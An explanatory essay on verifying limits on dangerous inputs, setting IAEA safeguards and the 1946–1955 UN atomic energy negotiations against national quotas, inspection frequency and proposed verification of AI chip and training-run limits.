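# Verifying Limits on Dangerous Inputs: National Quotas with Reporting or Continuous International Inspection

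## What does a limit on a dangerous input require a verifier to show?

Some technologies depend on an input that is scarce and hard to make. Nuclear weapons require fissile material, meaning certain forms of uranium or plutonium, and training the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems currently requires very large numbers of specialised chips. Governments that fear such a technology can therefore try to limit the input. Once they have agreed on a limit, each needs a way to tell whether the others are keeping to it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Diplomats have argued over two broad approaches since the United Nations first took up atomic energy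 in 1946. Governments can accept national quotas and report their own holdings at intervals, or they can accept international inspectors or instruments that stay in place all the time.

Under a hypothetical agreement, a country may hold 100 units of a dangerous input, and every January its government reports a stock of 95, with 60 units at one site and 35 at another. By itself, the report proves only that the government has committed itself to a number below the quota. That number may well be true, but a cheating government could send the same report. The report is still useful because inspectors learn from it where to go and what they should expect to find there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, starts its checks from reports of this kind, according to its guidance to governments.

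### Four ways to break the limit

The simplest violation is to lie about how much a known site holds. The larger site might hold 75 units instead of the 60 given in the January report, which would make the true total 110.

In a case of diversion, the government first truthfully reports 95 units. In March a truck takes 10 units from the smaller site to a weapons workshop, and the next January the government reports 95 again. A glossary of inspection terms, IAEA (2022), distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a large amount at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up over an accounting period. It also lists ways to hide the loss. A plant can overstate what it shipped or discarded, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

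Undeclared production happens at a third site that appears in no report. Every figure for the two declared sites can then be perfectly accurate. (A cheat can also make forbidden material inside a declared plant, for instance by slipping unreported uranium into an inspected reactor, leaving it there to turn partly into plutonium and taking it out again. The IAEA files this under misuse.)

In a breakout, the government holds its 95 units lawfully and reports them truthfully, then in June turns them to the forbidden use, either openly or faster than others can respond. This would also count as diversion under the IAEA's definition, which covers any removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities to make weapons. Breakout deserves a separate name because it depends much less on secrecy than quiet diversion, which fails if anyone notices. The government only has to finish before anyone can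 stop it, so even prompt detection may come too late.

Inspection planners divide up the problem in much the same way. In countries with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, the IAEA tries to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. For AI, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, want a verifier to keep monitored chips from forbidden uses, bring every newly made chip under monitoring, and find existing chips that are out of sight. Neither list has a separate entry for breakout. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and leave the response to others, although responding is most of the problem in a breakout.

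### Correct and complete declarations

Suppose inspectors visit both sites in the invented country and count 95 units, all where the government said they were. This shows that the declaration is correct but not that it is complete, because the government could have left other units off it.

Correctness is a bounded job, and inspectors can even put odds on it. Say the 95 units sit in 95 containers and the government has swapped five of them for dummies. If inspectors open 35 containers at random, with instruments that never misread, the chance that all five dummies are among the 60 they leave shut is

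(60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56) / (95 × 94 × 93 × 92 × 91) ≈ 0.09,

so they have about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one. That is close to IAEA practice, in which planners choose how many items to check by aiming for a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detection. Real instruments do misread, which lowers the odds. But nobody can do this sum for the third site, since there is no list of all the places where it might be.

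To judge whether a country's declaration is complete, a verifier has to check it against indirect signs, such as trade records, environmental samples, published information and tips from other governments. For about twenty years the IAEA concentrated in practice on material that governments had reported. That changed in the early 1990s, after undeclared nuclear work was discovered in countries with comprehensive agreements. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, a further agreement under which a country gives inspectors more information and lets them into more places. Even with better tools, the agency depends on co-operation from a country that may have something to hide. An article in the IAEA's Bulletin conceded that the agency cannot deal effectively with completeness unless the country concerned co-operates to a high degree.

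The agency's yearly findings suggest how much harder completeness is to verify. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 countries, 137 of which had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded for 75 of the 137 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. This does not imply that it suspected them, since it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. The agency infers its conclusion about all nuclear material from finding no indication of hidden material or activity in the information it has. It speaks of "credible assurances" and accepts that absolute assurance is impossible.

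### What each form of checking can detect

A quota is the largest amount of an input that an agreement lets one country produce, hold or use. It doesn't detect anything, but it limits breakout by capping how much a government can lawfully have when it decides to abandon the agreement. If one weapon takes 25 units, a stock of 95 is enough for three.

A national declaration is a government's own periodic report of what it holds, makes and uses. Under comprehensive nuclear safeguards agreements, governments report changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred, and send a balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. This method, called material balance accounting, compares a plant's books with a physical count. If a plant starts with 95 units, receives 20 and ships 12, its books should show 103. If the staff then count 101, the plant has to explain the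 two-unit difference. A small gap may come from measurement error rather than theft. Detailed books can expose a careless false report, since one plant's shipments have to match another's receipts, but a government that controls both plants can make both sets of books agree.

In periodic inspection, international inspectors visit at intervals to compare the declaration with what is on site. In the IAEA's version, the routine inspection, they check reports against plant records and verify the material's location, quantity and composition. The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere, though it may make some visits unannounced. A plant with very little material gets at most one routine visit a year. These visits are good at catching false figures, but they catch diversion only afterwards, and only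 if the plant has not temporarily replaced the missing material. Inspectors sometimes visit several plants at once so that a government cannot show them the same borrowed material twice.

Continuous inspection is uninterrupted observation of a site by resident inspectors or by sealed instruments under international control. The IAEA seeks continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of the stock and of everything that flows in and out, which does not always require a person on site. With such a record, the delay between a diversion or the start of a breakout and the alarm depends on how long someone takes to receive and interpret the signal, rather than on the time between visits. Continuous inspection of the other two sites reveals nothing directly about the third, although it may make a secret plant harder to run if that plant needs supplies from a watched one.

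A special inspection, which some treaties call a challenge inspection, is a visit outside the routine schedule, made because a violation is suspected or the routine information is inconsistent. Inspectors may go to places that are not on the ordinary list, so this form of inspection is the best suited to finding undeclared production. But someone must already have an idea where to look, and the IAEA must first consult the government, which gives the government some time.

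International ownership goes further than any of these. An international body owns the material or runs the plants itself, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946. The body keeps its own accounts, so it does not have to rely on national figures. Any national plant for making the material would be illegal, so a verifier who found one would not have to determine its purpose. Verifiers would still have to find such plants, and a government could still send soldiers to seize an international plant on its soil.

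| | False figure | Diversion | Undeclared production | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota alone | No | No | No | No, but it caps the stock available |
| National declaration | Only if other records contradict it | Only if the books fail to balance | No | No |
| Periodic inspection | Yes, at the next visit | Afterwards, if the gap is still there | Not at unlisted sites | Only if a visit happens to fall in time |
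| Continuous inspection | Yes | Soon after it starts | Not at unlisted sites | Early warning at watched sites |
| Special inspection | Yes, given a suspicion | Yes, given a suspicion | Yes, given a place to look | Seldom in time |
| International ownership | The owner keeps the books | As a loss from the owner's stock | Not by itself | As an open seizure |

A quota limits how much of an input a country may have, while inspection is one way to check how much it has. An agreement can include either or both. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their civil nuclear material, but it doesn't limit the amount. An American export rule of November 2026 sets a numerical threshold and leaves most of the checking to companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters need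 a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American measure of chip power. That is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. The threshold is one government's licensing rule rather than a quota agreed between governments, but it shows that a numerical limit can exist without international inspectors.

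The size of a quota also affects how hard it is to verify. If the limit is 100 and the true stock is 95, a measurement error of six units is enough to leave the verifier unsure whether the country is in breach. Under a limit of zero, the verifier only has to find one unit to establish a breach.

### The two inputs

Mined uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Uranium-235 is fissile, meaning that even a slow neutron can split it. The split releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants usually separate them by their small difference in weight, today mostly by spinning uranium gas through long series of centrifuges. Most power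 reactors run on fuel enriched to 5 per cent or less. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as high enriched, and treats it as material that a country could use in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment.

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so countries make it in reactors. An atom of uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. The used fuel then contains plutonium mixed with intensely radioactive waste. To extract the plutonium, a country has to reprocess the fuel, which means dissolving it and separating the plutonium chemically.

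The material is the hard part of a bomb because both routes take specialised industrial plants that are expensive and difficult to build. A bomb needs only a small amount of the finished material. The IAEA plans its work around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium, or ten tonnes of natural uranium. Making weapon parts takes months if a country starts with low enriched uranium, but days if it starts with plutonium or high enriched uranium metal.

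The input for AI is computing capacity. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the many simple calculations that AI models require, and a data centre is a building that houses thousands of these chips and supplies them with power, cooling and fast connections. Developers use the chips for training, in which they build a model by running huge amounts of data through it and gradually adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. They also use them for inference, which means running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. The same chips can often do both.

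Engineers count the computation in a job in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. An H100 chip at full speed performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, or about 9 × 10^21 in 100 days. One of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size would need nearly 1,200 of these chips running at full speed for 100 days. In practice it would need more, since chips seldom work at full speed.

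All four violations have counterparts for chips. A government could understate the number of chips in a declared data centre, use declared chips for a forbidden training run, keep a whole data centre off the list, or openly use its entire lawful stock for such a run. Scher and Thiergart separate locating chips from showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run. They describe a low-technology method of locating chips that is close to nuclear practice. Governments report their chips, inspectors visit and count them, and cameras then monitor whether any are removed. Even a perfect count would not verify how the chips are used, however, because a government could break a rule on training without moving any of them.

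People disagree about whether to limit computing capacity, and those who favour limits have different reasons. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China because it wants to keep its lead in AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Researchers who study international limits tend to worry instead that advanced AI systems could themselves cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. Scher and Thiergart say the size of a training run is only sometimes a proxy for that risk, and that a treaty may be unnecessary, at least for a while, if the United States can hold its lead through export controls and good security. In an AP-NORC poll cited in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 27 per cent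 thought the pace about right, though the question was not about chips. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026 and had an obvious commercial interest, repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia*.

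## How did quotas, international ownership and inspection compete in the United Nations, 1946–1955?

In January 1946 the first General Assembly of the 51-member United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways to keep atomic energy peaceful and remove atomic weapons from national arsenals. The commission consisted of the eleven countries on the Security Council, plus Canada when it did not hold a seat there. When the commission first met, in June, the United States had about half a dozen atomic bombs and no other country had any. The delegates held more than 200 meetings, and in May 1948 they reported that further talks at their level would be useless. *A forerunner of the NPT?* is an account of the talks by Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation and helped write the paper that ended consideration of the Soviet proposals. By 1986, when he published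 the article, he had begun to wonder whether that was a mistake.

### The argument against relying on inspection

A committee led by Dean Acheson, the American Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants for a plan for the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. Its other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and executives from a telephone, a chemical and an electrical company. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The consultants began by looking for a way to make inspection provide security, but after seven weeks they agreed unanimously that inspection could not do this if governments went on running their own plants.

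Their argument starts from the technical fact that producing fissile material for power takes much the same work as producing it for bombs. If governments only promise not to build bombs, each can lawfully do most of the work of building one, and the others have only its assurance that it will stop there.

The consultants did not expect that word to reassure anyone for long. An atomic bomb is well suited to surprise attack, so every government would worry that a rival was secretly preparing one. That worry would give even a government that had signed in good faith a reason to start secret work.

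Inspectors would therefore have to be good enough to calm these fears, which the consultants thought would be very hard. They would have to control every stage from the ore to the weapon, along every route between them, because no check at a single point was reliable enough. They would need to know as much about a plant as its operators did. They could hardly search for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them, so they would also have to keep up with research, but an agency that only inspected would always lag behind.

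According to one estimate, a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. Besides reading accounts and instruments, they would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. They expected Americans to find foreign inspectors as obnoxious as anyone else would. Every question would imply that the host government might be lying, and sooner or later some official would obstruct, threaten or bribe an inspector, or be accused of it.

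Barnard and colleagues concluded that inspection alone could not protect honest countries as long as governments, or companies they controlled, were free to produce fissile material. They still considered inspection vital, but wanted to give inspectors a smaller and simpler job. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium and run the dangerous plants, while governments would keep only the safe activities, under licence. The authority's staff would learn the technology by using it, and their work would be more attractive than policing.

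Much of this argument rests on predictions about how people would behave, as the consultants said, and in March 1946 nobody had any experience of inspecting another country's atomic plants. The consultants also argued only against adding inspection to national programmes that were otherwise free to grow. That leaves open whether inspection might be enough if a treaty also capped what each country could make. The Soviet delegation raised this question within two years.

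### The majority plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier serving as the American delegate, presented his government's proposals on 14 June 1946. They closely followed the consultants' recommendations, but Baruch added severe punishments for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto them. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block sanctions, including sanctions against itself. Baruch wanted to remove that power only for atomic violations.

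Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador, proposed a treaty to ban the production, storage and use of atomic weapons. Countries that had any would destroy them within three months. Within six months each government would pass laws to punish violations, so each would police itself. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, and Goldschmidt describes the proposal as unilateral American disarmament with no means of checking the other side. On 30 December the commission adopted the principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

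Western diplomats and their scientific advisers spent much of 1947 turning the principles into what became known as the majority plan. Under it, the international agency would own all uranium and thorium from the moment they left the ground, and all fissile material made from them. The delegates debated over many sessions whether the agency should also own ore that was still underground, but left ownership of it to the country concerned. The agency would own and manage every plant that a government could readily use to make explosives, and license the less dangerous ones. It would also do its own research, including on weapons, so that its staff would recognise new methods of making them.

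Owning the known plants would not reveal a secret one, so the delegates also gave the agency wide powers to search. They mainly wanted to control uranium at the mine, which required a worldwide geological survey, because a government without ore could not run a secret plant for long. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), a background paper by congressional staff who plainly favoured the majority's side, describes some of the other tools. Governments would report specialised equipment such as gas centrifuges, large quantities of very pure graphite, and any big construction project that resembled a known atomic plant in size, location and use of heat or electricity.

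Even the most ambitious scheme on offer would not have let inspectors look anywhere at any time. In each two-year period the agency could carry out spot aerial surveys over 5 per cent of a country's territory or 2,000 square miles, whichever was larger. At that rate, inspectors who never flew over the same ground twice would need forty years to cover a large country, though less for a small one. The limit applied only to these spot surveys, and inspectors could ask for more flights, but some of the extra surveys required a warrant. So did visits to private or restricted property that local people could not enter. The Joint Committee staff also noticed that the plan did nothing to protect an informant who told the agency about a violation in his own country.

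### Why quotas, if the agency owned the plants?

Even if an international agency owned every dangerous plant, a government could still seize the plants on its own soil, which is why the number in each country would be limited.

Suppose the agency runs ten identical plants, each holding enough material for two bombs. If eight are in one country and two in another, the first country could seize enough for sixteen bombs and the second only enough for four. With five plants in each country, either could match a seizure by the other. An equal split would not prevent a seizure, but it would remove much of the military advantage of seizing first.

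Barnard and colleagues had required, as one of their tests for any plan, that a country such as the United States remain relatively secure compared with any other if the arrangement collapsed. They proposed to spread the authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, an idea that became known as "strategic balance". The majority plan turned this idea into a system of quotas for reactors and other atomic plants. In the terms of the first section, ownership defended against quiet diversion and quotas defended against breakout.

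The delegates never settled the numbers for the quotas. In October 1948 Sweden's delegate, Rickard Sandler, complained that the commission had found no solution for where to put the plants or how to share out the quotas, according to the United Nations' *Hundred and Forty-Eighth Meeting* (1948). Quotas based on population would have distributed plants very differently from quotas based on existing industry or demand for electricity, and a country with no plant would have gained nothing from a balance between its neighbours. It was also unclear how much the agency could decide for itself, which would matter a good deal to a government that feared being outvoted. Goldschmidt recalls that the agency was to fix the quotas for mining, whereas a list of principles that Britain circulated in 1949 placed the quotas for production and dangerous plants in the treaty.

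Storage raised a similar difficulty. If the agency kept surplus plutonium and enriched uranium under guard, an aggressor could seize them too, and other countries might have little warning. Destroying the surplus would remove the danger but waste valuable fuel. The Joint Committee staff noted in 1950 that the commission had given this problem relatively little attention.

### The Soviet offer of June 1947

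On 11 June 1947 Gromyko presented a second plan. Governments would keep their mines and plants, and an International Control Commission would inspect them. The commission would have the same member countries as the Atomic Energy Commission and work within the framework of the Security Council, but it would have its own inspectors, chosen internationally.

The inspectors would visit mines and plants at varying intervals. They could weigh, measure and analyse material, check stocks, and compare what they found with the plant's accounts. They could study how a plant worked as far as needed to control the use of the material. The commission could demand reports and explanations from any government and lay down rules of "technological control" for the plants. If it suspected a violation of the ban on atomic weapons, it could open a special investigation. It could recommend action against a violator,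 but only the Security Council could take it.

This plan was a real change from 1946, when Gromyko had offered no international inspection. The day after he presented it, Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris that the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty.

Western delegates asked why the inspectors could not stay at the plants all the time. The Soviet delegates answered that continuous inspection would cease to be inspection and "become supervision and management". This answer suited a government that wanted few foreigners in its factories, but it was also reasonable. The American consultants had written that inspectors would have to know a plant as well as its operators did, and had reported an estimate of 300 inspectors for one plant. That many foreigners, following every operation and able to question anyone, would be close to running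 the plant. The Americans decided that the international agency should run it, while the Soviet delegates decided that the agency should not be there continuously. Still, the majority planned to leave the less dangerous plants under national management with international inspection, so its delegates evidently believed that inspectors could watch a plant closely without managing it.

The two sides briefly seemed to be moving closer on quotas. On 11 August 1947 Gromyko said the idea deserved "attention and serious consideration". The Joint Committee staff recorded this in their chronology as Soviet consent in principle, which overstated his remark. In 1948 Andrei Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign minister, went further and claimed that quotas could make international ownership unnecessary.

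This claim has some merit, because a low quota limits breakout whoever owns the plant. But the majority also wanted international ownership to stop managers who answered to their own government from quietly removing material, which a quota doesn't prevent. Inspectors would have had to establish that each country was within its limit and had no secret plant. Since periodic visits were the only routine check, Vyshinsky's proposal would have depended mostly on inspection, the part of the Soviet plan that the majority trusted least.

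On 23 November 1949, two months after President Truman announced an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union, Vyshinsky said that the Soviet government no longer favoured quotas. By 1950, according to the Joint Committee staff, Soviet officials were calling quotas an instrument of "American domination".

### The rejection of April 1948

The majority never treated the Soviet plan as a basis for negotiation. On 5 April 1948 the commission rejected it by nine votes to two, after experts from Canada, China, France and the United Kingdom had written a joint statement against it. The experts said the plan would not prevent the diversion of atomic material, gave inspectors no effective way to find secret activities, and did not provide for prompt and effective enforcement.

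The objection about diversion was sound but incomplete. Periodic visits reveal a loss only after it happens, but how much this matters depends on the amount removed and the time between visits. The majority did not show that every possible schedule of visits would be too infrequent, although an American technical paper of 1946 included an attempt to define how many secret bombs would be too many. The experts also complained that the plan would not "prevent" diversion, which no inspector can do. An international manager might prevent it, but a government could still corrupt the agency's staff. The Joint Committee staff asked what would keep employees loyal to the agency rather than to a government.

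The Soviet Union objected strongly to the majority's proposal. Gromyko told the UN Security Council on 16 June 1948 that his government would not let any branch of its economy come under foreign control, according to the record of the Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He listed what the Americans found missing from his plan: that the agency should own the plants, manage them, and decide which countries could build new ones. He predicted that American industrialists and financiers would use the agency as an obedient tool.

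The part about financiers was propaganda, but the Soviet Union had reason to fear being outvoted. The commission had twelve members when Canada sat separately, and ten of them usually took the American side. An agency with a similar membership could have refused the Soviet Union permission to build power stations, at a time when nobody knew how important atomic power would become. Sandler preferred the majority plan but wanted the treaty to include safeguards for countries that feared being permanently in the minority. A few private commentators thought useful atomic power was still ten or twenty years away and proposed dismantling all high-powered reactors in the meantime, which would have left much less to own or inspect.

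The majority's case was strongest on clandestine activity. When the British asked how the Soviet plan would work, the Soviet delegation replied that inspectors would normally visit only declared plants, and that special investigations were possible only if someone suspected a violation of the convention banning atomic weapons. Hiding a mine or an enrichment plant would violate the separate convention on control, and it was not clear that this would justify a special investigation. The Joint Committee staff suggested that there might be no grounds for one until a country had suffered an atomic attack. That seems unfair, because the Soviet draft convention of 1946 banned producing and storing atomic weapons as well as using them, so evidence of a secret bomb factory should have been enough. But inspectors would have had trouble finding such evidence if they could not search for it without already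 having some.

A wider search, on the other hand, threatened the secrecy of Soviet military and industrial locations, which Goldschmidt explains Soviet leaders relied on as protection against an American atomic attack. A search for uranium mines and hidden plants thorough enough to satisfy the majority would inevitably have revealed many other sites and produced much of a target list. This worry was reasonable, since the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union did not yet. The majority had no good answer to it, and the Soviet delegates could not explain how an agency that stayed away from secret places would find secret plants.

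The objection about enforcement mainly concerned the veto. If the control commission caught the Soviet Union cheating, it could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block them. Gromyko replied that the Charter gave only the Security Council the power to impose sanctions, and that without the veto the United States would use its majority to dictate decisions.

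At the meeting on 4 October 1948, India's delegate, Sir Benegal Rau, proposed a compromise. He compared the future agency to the International Court of Justice, whose judges decide cases by majority. If a country ignores a judgment, the injured party can go to the Security Council, where the veto applies. The agency could likewise take its ordinary decisions by simple majority, provided its members were competent, objective and internationally recruited, and only the use of force would go to the council. Rau thought the two sides were closer than they sounded. A Canadian resolution endorsing the majority's work and a new Soviet resolution both called for more drafting, and he asked whether the commission could go ahead with it and settle the remaining differences in the process.

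His proposal would have resolved a good deal, because most of an agency's decisions concern accounts, access and technical rules and do not require force. But the American delegate, Warren Austin, called it less effective than the existing plan because the veto would still apply to sanctions. New Zealand's delegate, James Thorn, preferred to keep sanctions in the Security Council but have its permanent members agree in advance not to use the veto in atomic cases.

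Neither change could probably have forced a great power to comply. If the Soviet Union or the United States had decided to keep its bombs, a UN vote would have given other countries a legal right to act, but acting would have meant risking a war. They could do that without a vote, since the Charter recognises a right of self-defence. The veto affected the legality of punishment much more than its likelihood. Inspectors could realistically provide a clear and early warning, which the American consultants had also listed as a requirement.

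### Which had to come first, the ban or the control?

Even full agreement on inspection would not have settled what to do about the American bombs. In 1947 the Soviet delegation insisted that the ban on atomic weapons be signed, ratified and in force before countries concluded the convention on control. In April 1948 the experts replied that no nation could be expected to give up its atomic weapons without assurance that others could not make them.

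The American timetable had the opposite fault. Under the original proposals, the United States would hand over its technical knowledge, then its plants, then its fissile material, and only at the end its weapons laboratories and bombs. But surveying uranium would be one of the agency's first jobs, so foreign surveyors would have entered the Soviet Union long before the United States gave up its last bomb. In the letter that accompanied the consultants' report, Acheson's committee stressed that the United States did not have to stop making bombs when the agency started work. It would have to stop at some stage, but the committee left the government to decide when.

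In June 1948 Gromyko complained that the Americans had a detailed programme for controlling raw materials but would give no date for inspecting the plants that produced nuclear fuel, which were a step closer to making a bomb. The Soviet delegation had proposed inspecting all such plants as soon as a convention took effect, and had accepted an amendment to inspect the mines at the same time. The Americans called the matter untimely. On this point the Soviet proposal was stricter than the American one, at least on paper.

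Gromyko and Austin disagreed about whether a ban or control should come first. Gromyko argued that control was pointless until countries had agreed what they were controlling, and that the possibility of cheating alone was no objection, since it existed with any treaty. Austin pointed out that "destroying" a bomb meant little, because its metal case was easy to replace and everyone agreed that the nuclear material inside was too valuable to throw away. A ban without control would leave that material, the bomb's most important component, in the same hands. Austin's argument is more convincing on safety, but it does not address the position of a country that has no bombs and must wait while its rival keeps them.

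On 25 September 1948 the Soviet Union made a concession by proposing that both conventions take effect simultaneously. Sweden's delegation thought this was the right principle. The majority replied that control of a complicated new industry could not start immediately, so the ban and the controls would have to be introduced in stages. Dmitry Manuilsky, the delegate of Soviet Ukraine, quoted an American government book to show what he thought was the real reason for the majority's objection. According to him, the State Department warned in the book that under the two Soviet conventions the United States would lose its principal weapon, its stocks of nuclear fuel and its technical lead within thirty days.

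The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in November 1948 by 40 votes to 6, and asked the powers that had sponsored the commission to keep talking. The United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949) records their private meetings. At the second, on 16 August 1949, Britain's Sir Alexander Cadogan presented his list of principles, which put international control first and prohibition fourth. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, wanted to discuss prohibition first, arguing that without it there would be nothing to control. Cadogan replied that this might be good logic, but experience was against it, because countries with atomic weapons would want protection before they gave them up. John Hickerson, for the United States, wanted a single package. The delegates agreed only on the agenda, which would begin with prohibition. In January 1950 the Soviet delegation walked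 out over who should represent China.

### Moscow's later terms, 1952 and 1955

The Soviet position on continuous inspection changed after the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb. On 12 January 1952 Vyshinsky, by then foreign minister, told the General Assembly's political committee that his government would accept inspection on a continuing basis. But the ban on atomic weapons and the control system had to take effect at the same time, and inspectors could not interfere in states' domestic affairs.

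That second condition was a softer version of the 1947 objection. Inspectors could now stay, as long as they did not manage anything. But Vyshinsky's formula left open who would decide when an inspector's request amounted to interference. A government could call a request to enter a locked building at a military base either normal control or an intrusion into its internal affairs. The concession was real, but its extent would remain unclear until the parties wrote down what inspectors could see.

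On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union made its most extensive proposals so far. Inspectors would live permanently in each country and have access at all times to the places under control. But the Soviet government also admitted that, as long as countries distrusted one another, a state could evade any international control and secretly manufacture atomic and hydrogen weapons, even after a formal agreement. A country that relied on the controls might therefore get a false sense of security. As a first step, the Soviet Union proposed posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where observers could watch for preparations for a surprise attack.

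In 1948 the majority had told the Soviet Union that the inspectors it proposed would not find clandestine work. In 1955 the Soviet government said much the same about inspectors in general. The task had become harder by then, because a government had to account for its past production as well as its current production. The Joint Committee staff had warned in 1950 that as stocks of fissile material grew, it would be harder to tell whether a country had declared all of it. Goldschmidt makes the same point about bombs. The United States had about two dozen in mid-1948, and he believes it could not have hidden a significant number of them. By 1986 the two superpowers had tens of thousands, and either could easily have hidden some.

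### Goldschmidt's second thoughts

The majority had dismissed periodic inspection of national plants as a feeble scheme, but twenty years later the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted it for countries without nuclear weapons. Goldschmidt says the arguments he helped write in 1948 would undoubtedly have led to the rejection of that treaty too. He and his colleagues had called it completely unrealistic to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that all nations would be prevented from making them. By February 1986, 127 countries that had no atomic weapons had renounced them without that assurance.

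He finds the two schemes very similar. Under both, governments keep their plants, accept international checks on their material and have a right to peaceful research. The Soviet plan was broader in one respect, since inspectors would have visited uranium mines. Mines later escaped routine inspection because some of the main Western producers wanted to protect commercial secrets. He now thinks that he and his colleagues were so attached to the idea of world government that they rejected a good plan while holding out for a better one. In his view, they turned down the greatest opening of Soviet territory that Moscow ever offered.

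An important weakness of this comparison is that the Soviet plan of 1947 would have applied to every country, including the Soviet Union and the United States, while the treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and required inspection only of the others. The treaty's adoption shows that many governments could accept periodic inspection of nationally owned plants, but not that two hostile great powers would have trusted such inspection to keep both of them disarmed, which the majority doubted in 1948.

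Goldschmidt suspects that the Soviet leaders may have made the offer because they were sure the West would refuse it. As long as they insisted on putting the ban first, they ran no risk of having to open their plants. They were also much closer to a bomb than Western governments realised. Their first reactor had started up on Christmas Eve 1946, and they tested a weapon in August 1949. Even with goodwill, he thinks, the delegates would probably not have finished a treaty before that test. At most, he imagines, advanced negotiations might have led to an early non-proliferation treaty before the hydrogen bomb arrived, with only two nuclear powers and a limited number of bombs on each side.

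## How often must inspectors look for periodic checks to be enough?

The Western experts who rejected the Soviet plan in 1948 objected to periodic visits without working out how frequent the visits would have to be. That depends mainly on how long a government needs to make a weapon from material it has taken.

### The interval and the conversion time

Suppose inspectors visit a plutonium store on the first day of every month, and the government removes enough for a bomb on the second. The inspectors cannot discover the loss until their next visit, almost a month later. They then need time to analyse their measurements and rule out an innocent mistake, and other governments need time to agree on a response and carry it out. So for periodic checks to work even against the best-timed theft,

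interval between visits + time to analyse + time to respond < conversion time.

The IAEA defines conversion time as the time a country needs to turn nuclear material into the finished metal parts of an explosive. (For AI chips, the nearest equivalent is the time a prohibited training run takes.) The IAEA's estimates assume that the country already has the necessary plants, has practised the process with substitute materials, and has made and tested the rest of the bomb. They leave out the time needed to move the material to the workshop and assemble the weapon, so a country would probably need somewhat longer to make a weapon, and an unprepared country much longer.

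If conversion takes 90 days, analysis 20 and a response 40, visits have to be less than 30 days apart. If conversion takes only ten days, even daily visits would not be enough, because analysis and response alone take 60 days.

The table gives the IAEA's significant quantities and conversion times, with the timeliness goals from the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary. A timeliness goal is how soon inspectors aim to detect an abrupt diversion.

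| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or fresh mixed fuel | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg uranium-235, 10 tonnes natural or 20 tonnes depleted uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

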